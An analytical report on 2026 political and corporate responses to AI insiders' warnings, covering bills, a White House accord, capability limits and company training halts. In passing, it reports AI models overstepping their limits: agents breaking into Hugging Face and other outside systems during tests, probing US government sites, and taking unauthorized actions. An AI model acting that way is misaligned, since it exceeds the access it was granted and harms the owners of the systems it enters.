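The employees who spoke out mostly asked for narrow rules. Their best-known joint demand, the Right to Warn letter, was about freedom to speak. Legislators might have ignored 13 insiders calling for a legal limit on training that summer, but nobody can infer that from the response to a different request. The closest test is SB 1047, which insiders supported and which failed because Governor Newsom vetoed it. If he had signed it, the strictest American AI law of 2024 would have been one that former OpenAI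 staff had campaigned for.

Narrow proposals have also failed. Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties and would cost companies little unless they retaliated against someone, yet it has been stuck in committee for over 18 months. Steptoe's (2026) August tracker of selected federal AI bills lists only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. Congress's failure to pass limits on AI development is therefore weak evidence that legislators objected to limits in particular.

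Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who heard the insiders in 2024, still wanted broader rules two years later and were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Neither their views nor their timing can be credited to the former OpenAI staff, because both senators had supported licensing before the 2024 departures and made this push a week after Coxon resigned.

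## How governments and AI companies responded to the 2026 warnings

The 2026 warnings were followed by a rush of statements and bills, a voluntary accord at the White House and a federal task force, but Congress had apparently passed no law in response by early December. Much of the activity had begun before Coxon resigned, and its sponsors mostly cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models entered outside companies' systems during tests.

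| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish their letter on pacing | Statement |
| 3 September | Sanders announces a bill to pause advanced AI | Proposal |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Statement |
| 12 and 13 September | Amodei calls for pacing and says he mostly agrees with Coxon | Statement |
| 14 September | Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | Statement |
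| 18 September | California's governor speeds up an existing AI law | Binding order |
| 18 September | Chatbot subscribers sue four AI companies over an alleged slowdown agreement | Lawsuit |
| 23 September | Sanders unveils his bill | Proposal |
| 29 September | Trump and company leaders sign an accord | Voluntary agreement |
| 4 October | Trump announces the "Super Intelligence Force" | New body |
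| Early November | Trump says he does not mind guardrails | Statement |
| 19 November | Trump says he opposes robust regulation | Statement |
| 30 November | OpenAI's leaders propose shared limits on capability | Proposal |
| 4 December | Anthropic replies | Statement |

### Before Coxon resigned

The employees behind the July letter were less at odds with their companies' leaders than they appeared. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

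In late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which was the closest response to the letter's request for slowdown tools. Such a channel helps after an incident but does not slow anyone down. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump played down even this, saying he saw no reason to do more while America was ahead.

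The administration had already taken tougher action against particular models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. These restrictions came before the July letter, so neither the letter nor Coxon could have caused them.

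State legislators also spoke out before Coxon did. On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI asked companies to agree on a shared framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Sanders's bill to pause AI

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, before Coxon posted, so Coxon's resignation did not cause it. He promised the bill again the day after the post, which made it look like a response. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from his Senate office, cites the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and quotes promises by all three companies to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards.

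There is better evidence that the 2023 pause letter influenced Bernie Sanders. A draft bill from Sanders's Senate office (2026), dated 24 March 2026, quotes the letter's demand for a six-month halt and a later call by Hinton, Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence. The draft is very probably of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced the next day. The act would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

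Few of the warnings have left such a direct trace in legislation. But a senator who already distrusted technology companies would have looked for quotations to support his case, so the letter may only have helped him argue for a position he already held.

The September bill goes much further than the pause letter did. According to a summary by Sanders and Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.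 Casar, the bill's House sponsor, chairs that chamber's progressive caucus.

The summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably describe models already on sale in 2026. The bill might therefore freeze progress or force companies to withdraw existing products, depending on how a regulator interpreted "broad".

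The 3 September announcement already included the ban, the pause, the agency and the prison terms, so Coxon seems to have had little effect on the bill's contents. He may have helped it win support inside the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It is unclear whether any committee has considered the bill since, and like Grassley's bill it will expire in early January 2027.

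### Congress and British politicians

Within about 48 hours of the resignation, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee.

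One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The Republican leaders who controlled which bills came to a vote did not treat the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres.

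In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models, according to Lichtenberg. Neither was announcing government policy. The government gave its AI Security Institute more money in October, but it is unclear whether Coxon influenced that decision.

Cruz's reaction mattered more than most because he chairs the Senate's commerce committee and was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Senators rarely write a bipartisan bill in two days, so the talks had almost certainly begun before Coxon resigned.

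The senators were discussing much stronger powers than Congress had passed before. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that companies would have to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could block unsafe models and that the law would override state AI laws.

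*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, one day after the report that it was gaining ground. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election. The most viral AI warning so far had coincided with the most promising negotiation in Congress, but three weeks later the senators still had no agreement.

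### The companies' replies

Anthropic's official response was bland. According to paddo, the company told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, while its own researchers were saying publicly that Coxon was right. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he shared Coxon's worry about AI systems that improve themselves. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Coxon had said that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo argues that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem in order to keep building.

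That criticism is fair about the remedy, but Amodei was not simply taking advantage of Coxon's popularity. He had signed the July letter, and his company had asked for a coordinated pause mechanism in June. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the essay and how many people read it, but probably didn't change his views.

### What prompted Trump's statements

In his "hoax" post of 14 September, Trump was replying to company leaders and did not mention Coxon. He began by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He then said that China would do nothing to hold AI back, and complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. The text of the post is preserved in a link in an article by Solender.

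Several of those leaders had called for a slowdown in the preceding days, and AI-related shares fell worldwide that Monday. If Coxon's resignation prompted those calls, it indirectly helped provoke the president into dismissing the danger.

Fifteen days later, and five weeks before the midterms, Trump signed an accord with Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Rugaber and colleagues write that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, including fears about data centres. The executives also agreed to reassure local communities by giving more money to schools or reducing energy costs. Trump had not changed his mind about limits, since he promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology.

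At the signing, Trump said he would appoint about ten people to watch over AI and name someone to oversee the accord within days. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that he had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force's name and timing suggest that it grew out of the accord, but it is unclear whether it is the group of about ten people he had described.

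In early November, Reuters reported Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He could accept light rules and still oppose strict ones, and the September accord had already said that it might make sense to turn its voluntary steps into light rules of that kind over time. His party's heavy losses in the midterms may have softened his tone, but neither remark has a documented explanation.

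### Antitrust law and shared limits

Antitrust law can stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, particularly when the companies were still releasing new models. Even so, the case gave the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage the coordination that the July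 letter had called for. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. It is unclear whether the government has granted Amodei's request.

OpenAI made the most specific proposal on 30 November. Altman and Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Pachocki's suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word that actually appeared in a text of $N$ words, then

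$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and one that gave each a probability of one in five would score 5. Lower scores are better, so the limit would be a minimum score.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. That training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became steadily more powerful.

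### What the companies have bound themselves to do

No company appears to have accepted a legally enforceable limit on how capable its models may become. Under the White House accord, the closest thing to a common commitment, each company is supposed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and have a board committee review the results. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding". Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps.

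The table compares the accord with the earlier promises that Sanders's office quoted and with the work that companies reported halting in 2026. A dash means that these sources contain nothing on that point.

| Company | Signed the accord | Earlier promise, if safeguards fall behind | Work halted in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Pause scaling or delay deployment (2023) | Some evaluations |
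| OpenAI | Yes | Halt further development (2025) | Some evaluations, model training and the rollout of one model |
| Meta | Yes | Stop development (2025) | — |
| Google | Yes | — | — |
| xAI | Yes | — | — |

Sanders's office said that none of the three companies with earlier promises had taken meaningful steps to honour them. That is a little harsh on OpenAI. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, and in late September it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But all the promises let each company decide for itself whether its safeguards have fallen behind, which weakens them. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the break-in might have reached the level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

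### Were the incidents the real cause?

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its own models had done something similar. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Meta later acknowledged an incident of its own.

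Politicians who explained their proposals in writing relied mostly on these incidents. Sanders did so in his announcement, five days before Coxon resigned. Common Dreams reports that on the same day two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. When Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill a week after the resignation, they wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Their bill, which would set up a federal programme to evaluate AI systems, predates both the incidents and the resignation. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says it was introduced on 29 September 2025.

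Campaigners gave the warnings more credit. On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" together required a strong response (ARI 2026). It asked for mandatory standards and independent audits, and for states to remain free to set stricter rules.

Written reasons can understate the effect of a warning, because it is safer to cite an incident that a company has admitted than one researcher's opinion. Dozens of members of Congress spoke up in the three days after Coxon's posts, though the incidents had already been public for over a month. The summer recess may explain some of that delay, but the statements came too soon after the posts for it to explain all of it. Without Coxon, Sanders's bill and the Senate talks would probably have gone ahead much as they did, but it is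 more plausible that he prompted the calls for a special session and a select committee.

The incidents also had some of their effect through the warnings. They alarmed employees before the July letter, and Amodei's essay opened with the break-in at Hugging Face. A politician who responded to Amodei was therefore responding to both the incident and the warning, and comparing dates cannot show how much each contributed.

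### What had become law

Congress does not appear to have passed any law limiting advanced AI between July and early December. Cruz had said his committee might still take up a bill between the election and the new Congress, but it is unclear whether it did.

California took the clearest binding government action after Coxon resigned. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed an executive order to speed up an existing state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti places the order among a series of announcements by possible 2028 presidential candidates who wanted to show that they took the issue seriously. Coxon may therefore have influenced its timing by making AI more prominent. The local measures that voters passed in November are also binding, but they restrict data centres, not what companies may build in them.

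Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and many of them had spoken of addressing AI that year. To pass a law, they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

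## What the record suggests about a pause by one company

Some advocates of slowing AI argue that a leading company could persuade people by stopping development at great expense, even though letters and resignations have not persuaded them. People discount warnings from companies that keep building the thing they warn about. They argue that if one of these companies gave up its lead and much of its value, the public would find it hard to dismiss the warning as advertising. Competitors would have to explain how they could do safely what it could not, and politicians would have grounds to act beyond one researcher's opinion.

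Two of the companies' critics have unintentionally supplied part of this argument, because a real halt would answer their complaints. After Anthropic called in June 2026 for a coordinated way to pause, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks mocked companies that warn AI could end humanity and "then race ahead anyway", according to *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal* (2026). The researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed that the company with the best model stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He was complaining that Anthropic kept its best model for that research, and he doesn't want a slowdown.

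Anthropic disputes the argument. Its essay *When AI builds itself*, which contains the June proposal, accepts that one company could pause immediately. But it argues that this would mainly change who was ahead, and would not create "the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that if it halted, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Calcalist, Coxon described the same belief among Anthropic's staff, who "believe no one else will act responsibly".

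Pausing would hurt Anthropic, so the company has an interest in thinking a pause pointless, but others without that interest agree. A Lawfare analysis of antitrust law concluded that a unilateral pause would achieve little. The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubts that any moratorium could work, because every government and every firm in the industry would have to obey it. These objections are mostly about rivals who would keep developing AI. Events in 2026 offer some evidence on the separate question of whether a pause would persuade anyone.

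### Withholding Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software. Anthropic reported that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was less certain. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

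The public waited about two months for a model of this kind, but Anthropic kept developing new ones. Delaying a release protects people from customers who would misuse a model, but not from a model that misbehaves inside the company, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Delaying a model's release also hurts a company less than halting development. The company loses sales during a delay but can still use the model to build its successor. Anthropic had much to gain from this, since Nolan (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. A halt stops work on the successor, which puts the company's lead at risk.

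No pollster seems to have asked about the restriction before and after it happened. The closest evidence is the Reuters/Ipsos question on AI's effect on society, and every reading from March to August was below September's 39%. These polls could have missed a rise of a point or two in April, but not a large and lasting one.

Officials reacted more visibly. Britain's AI Security Institute warned about the model, and the US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security, according to the National University of Singapore. The order was binding, which few responses to warnings have been. But it only limited who could use the models and left Anthropic free to build better ones. Officials worried about hacking would have had the same reason to act even if Anthropic had never held the earlier model back.

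### The training halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training later in the year, which is closer to a pause by one company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first halt, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed the second. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported the third as it began.

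| Company | Work halted | Length | When the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | 31 August, when most of it had resumed |
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models | About four weeks | Late September, as it began |

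The first two halts were partial. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks ended, but Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

The summer's incidents are a likelier cause of these first two halts than the July letter, though *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter. OpenAI wrote that it had paused some uses of its models immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, which came before the letter. Anthropic's halt followed its own incidents.

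OpenAI's example probably did not cause Anthropic's halt either, since Anthropic seems to have begun its halt before OpenAI published its account on 18 August. But it may have affected what Anthropic disclosed. On 21 August, Heath (2026) asked in *Will Anthropic slow down?* what would make the company slow down, and ten days later Anthropic revealed that it already had. A rival's pause can therefore press a company to account for its own conduct, which is a small part of what advocates predict.

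The August halt did not drive customers away. OpenAI had launched the delayed model, GPT-6 Astra, by 11 September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by then heavy use had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The article also reports that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Two weeks later OpenAI halted training on its own, and no rival appears to have joined it.

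The September halt was public from the start, so it is the best available test of how governments respond. That week, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. He signed the voluntary accord with the companies a few days later. There is no sign that the halt led to a law or an official order before Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported its end on 24 October. But lawmakers had reacted to the incidents themselves. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the context of the summer's security failures.

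### How a pause differs from a resignation

The table sets out the main differences and how each should affect the response, if people reason as the advocates expect.

| Feature | Resignation | Pause by a leading company | Should make the response | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sacrifice | Salary, sometimes shares | Revenue, market value, perhaps the lead | Stronger | No study isolates it |
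| Private evidence | Confidentiality limits what the speaker can reveal | The company can publish its tests | Stronger, if it publishes | Indirect, from the reaction to Hubinger |
| Duration | Usually permanent | Temporary | Stronger while it lasts, weaker if it ends early | None |
| Suspected commercial motive | Low | High | Weaker | Critics' replies to Anthropic in June |
| Effect on rivals | Slight | They may follow or overtake | Stronger or weaker | No rival seems to have followed OpenAI in September |
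| Effect on customers | None | They wait longer for better models | Weaker, if they leave | OpenAI's customers stayed in August |

A company's sacrifice would be far larger in dollars than Kokotajlo's. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion in June, so a 1% fall would cost them about $10 billion, roughly 5,000 times what he had at stake. But he risked about 85% of his family's wealth, so an observer who judges sincerity by the share of wealth at risk might find him more convincing than a company that lost a tenth of its value.

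The size of the sacrifice matters because it helps observers rule out selfish motives. Let $C$ be what a pause costs the company, and $G$ what it gains in publicity, goodwill or rules that burden its rivals. A company that cares only about profit will pause if $G>C$. One that also fears its own technology counts the harm it expects to avoid, $D$, and will pause if $G+D>C$. A pause is therefore evidence of real fear only when

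$$G<C<G+D$$

Outsiders have to guess at all three quantities. If a company is short of computing power, stopping a large training run frees some for paying customers and reduces $C$. If it is about to sell shares to the public, a reputation for caution may increase $G$. Critics raised such suspicions in 2026. NUS questioned why Anthropic had proposed a pause days after filing confidentially for a share sale, and Siddiqui discussed OpenAI's interest in slowing alongside its shortage of computing power.

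A six-month halt would be harder to explain away than a two-week one, because $C$ grows with every model the company doesn't release. OpenAI said its August changes had brought "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. Heath thought investors would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been publicly traded.

People also have to believe that the work has stopped. Anyone can check that a researcher has left a company, but Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo. Nobody outside the company could respond to Anthropic's halt in August because they did not know about it. To persuade people, a company would need to announce the halt at the start and let outsiders inspect its computing clusters.

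A company can offer better evidence than a departing employee can, because it can publish the test results that alarmed it and invite independent experts to repeat the tests. It loses this advantage if, like Sutskever, it gives no reasons. Hubinger's support seems to have helped Coxon's warning spread, which suggests that confirmation from a whole company would have even more influence, though this is evidence about attention rather than belief.

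A pause's duration could strengthen or weaken its effect. A resignation is one event, while a six-month halt would give journalists a new story whenever a rival replied or released a better model. But when the halt ended, many people would assume the danger had passed. OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. If short halts become routine, the public may see them as ordinary corporate events, like product recalls.

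### A six-month halt, step by step

Suppose that in January 2027 a leading AI company announces that for six months it will not train any model more powerful than its current best. It keeps selling existing products, publishes the evidence behind its decision and asks governments to make its rivals pause too.

**Attention.** The three resignation posts with published counts drew between about 1 million and 169 million views on X. The most senior speakers did not get the most views, so the company's prominence does not guarantee a count near the top of that range. A pause would very probably get more press coverage than Sharma's resignation did, since it would affect investors and customers as well as people who follow AI safety. A count of views or articles for OpenAI's September halt would be the best guide, but nobody seems to have published one.

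The Reuters/Ipsos poll taken after Coxon's posts is consistent with a rise of at most nearly eight points in the share of Americans who call AI's effect negative. A ten-point rise from the halt would be a larger shift than all of September's news produced. If the halt reached as many people as September's news about slowing AI did (69%), about one in seven of them would have to change their answer to produce that rise.

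A halt might persuade more people than a resignation did, but no measurement supports an estimate of how many more. No known experiment has compared participants told that a company stopped work with participants told that it only issued a warning. OpenAI's halt began five days after the Reuters/Ipsos interviews ended, and no published poll appears to have repeated their question while training was stopped.

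In October, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, even though OpenAI's training had been on hold for most of that month and Coxon had resigned only weeks earlier. If a longer halt had the same effect, AI would remain a minor voting issue.

A pause could have a larger effect through people's savings. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after company leaders merely called for slower development. If a real halt cut the value of pensions, more people would rank AI among their main concerns, but some of them would want the company to start training again. The earlier warnings provide no basis for estimating how many would want this.

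**Government action.** Past intervals give a rough idea of what could happen in six months, although the warning was not always the cause.

| Response | Time after the warning |
| --- | --- |
| Calls for urgent action in Congress | Two days after Coxon resigned |
| California's order speeding up an existing law | Ten days after Coxon resigned |
| Voluntary accord at the White House | Three weeks after Coxon resigned |
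| International summit at Bletchley Park | Five months after the extinction statement |
| California's SB 53 | Sixteen months after Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI |

Everything in the table except the new law happened within six months. A binding response during the halt would therefore more likely come from powers officials already had, such as export controls, than from Congress. Legislators could move faster if a bill were ready, but none of the earlier warnings led to a new federal law within six months.

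An international agreement would take even longer. Anthropic says a credible pause would need to include several well-resourced companies in more than one country, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. It would also need rules for what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic notes that verification systems for other technologies took decades to build.

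Rivals could act sooner than governments. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a global pause under certain conditions, according to *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal*. Lawfare explains that antitrust law is little obstacle if each company decides for itself, even under public pressure. But Hassabis's support depends on others stopping too, and Anthropic's essay sets a similar condition, which a halt by one company would only partly meet.

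In July the company would have to decide whether to resume. If its rivals had kept going, it would probably have lost ground, and a second halt would hurt it more than the first and impress people less. OpenAI ended its September halt after overhauling its security, without waiting for rivals or governments to act. No company has yet had to choose between resuming without the rules it asked for and falling further behind.

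### An occasion for action, or attention without law

Most Americans already favour slower development, so on the hopeful reading a pause could succeed without changing many minds, as long as it gave politicians a reason to act on a view that voters hold but seldom vote on. Lichtenberg describes this in terms of the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can take without damaging their careers. A halt by a leading company could widen that range, because a senator who proposed a limit would be asking rival companies to do what one successful business had already done.

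Politicians have changed course quickly on AI before. Lichtenberg reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed data centres into their states but moved to pause or restrict them in summer 2026. They were responding to residents' immediate local complaints, so their reversals are a weaker precedent for action on a danger that voters cannot see.

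A halt would also give the company a strong motive to lobby for a limit on all AI companies, because it would fall further behind its rivals every week that they continued. Most AI companies have reason to resist such limits, which would slow them down. No earlier warning had a trillion-dollar company working full time to turn it into law. Critics would call this regulatory capture, as they did in 2023, and the company could answer them only by supporting rules that restricted it as much as they restricted its competitors.

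On the other reading, a pause would attract a great deal of attention but lead to very little legislation. Binding limits have rarely followed the warnings since 2023, and one company's pause would not remove the obstacles to them. Trump could still veto a federal law, and he would still argue that slowing down helps China. NUS argues that even complying with a coordinated pause would be strategically irrational for either the United States or China.

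The record supports this second reading more, because it contains no example of a company's halt leading to a binding limit on its rivals. But the halts of 2026 were a poor test of the idea, because they lasted weeks and the companies presented them as time to repair their own security. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that they were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI promised in September to resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which implied that it could solve the problem itself and left legislators with little to do. A company that stopped because it believed nobody knew how to continue safely would be asking governments for much more, and no government has yet had to respond to such a request.
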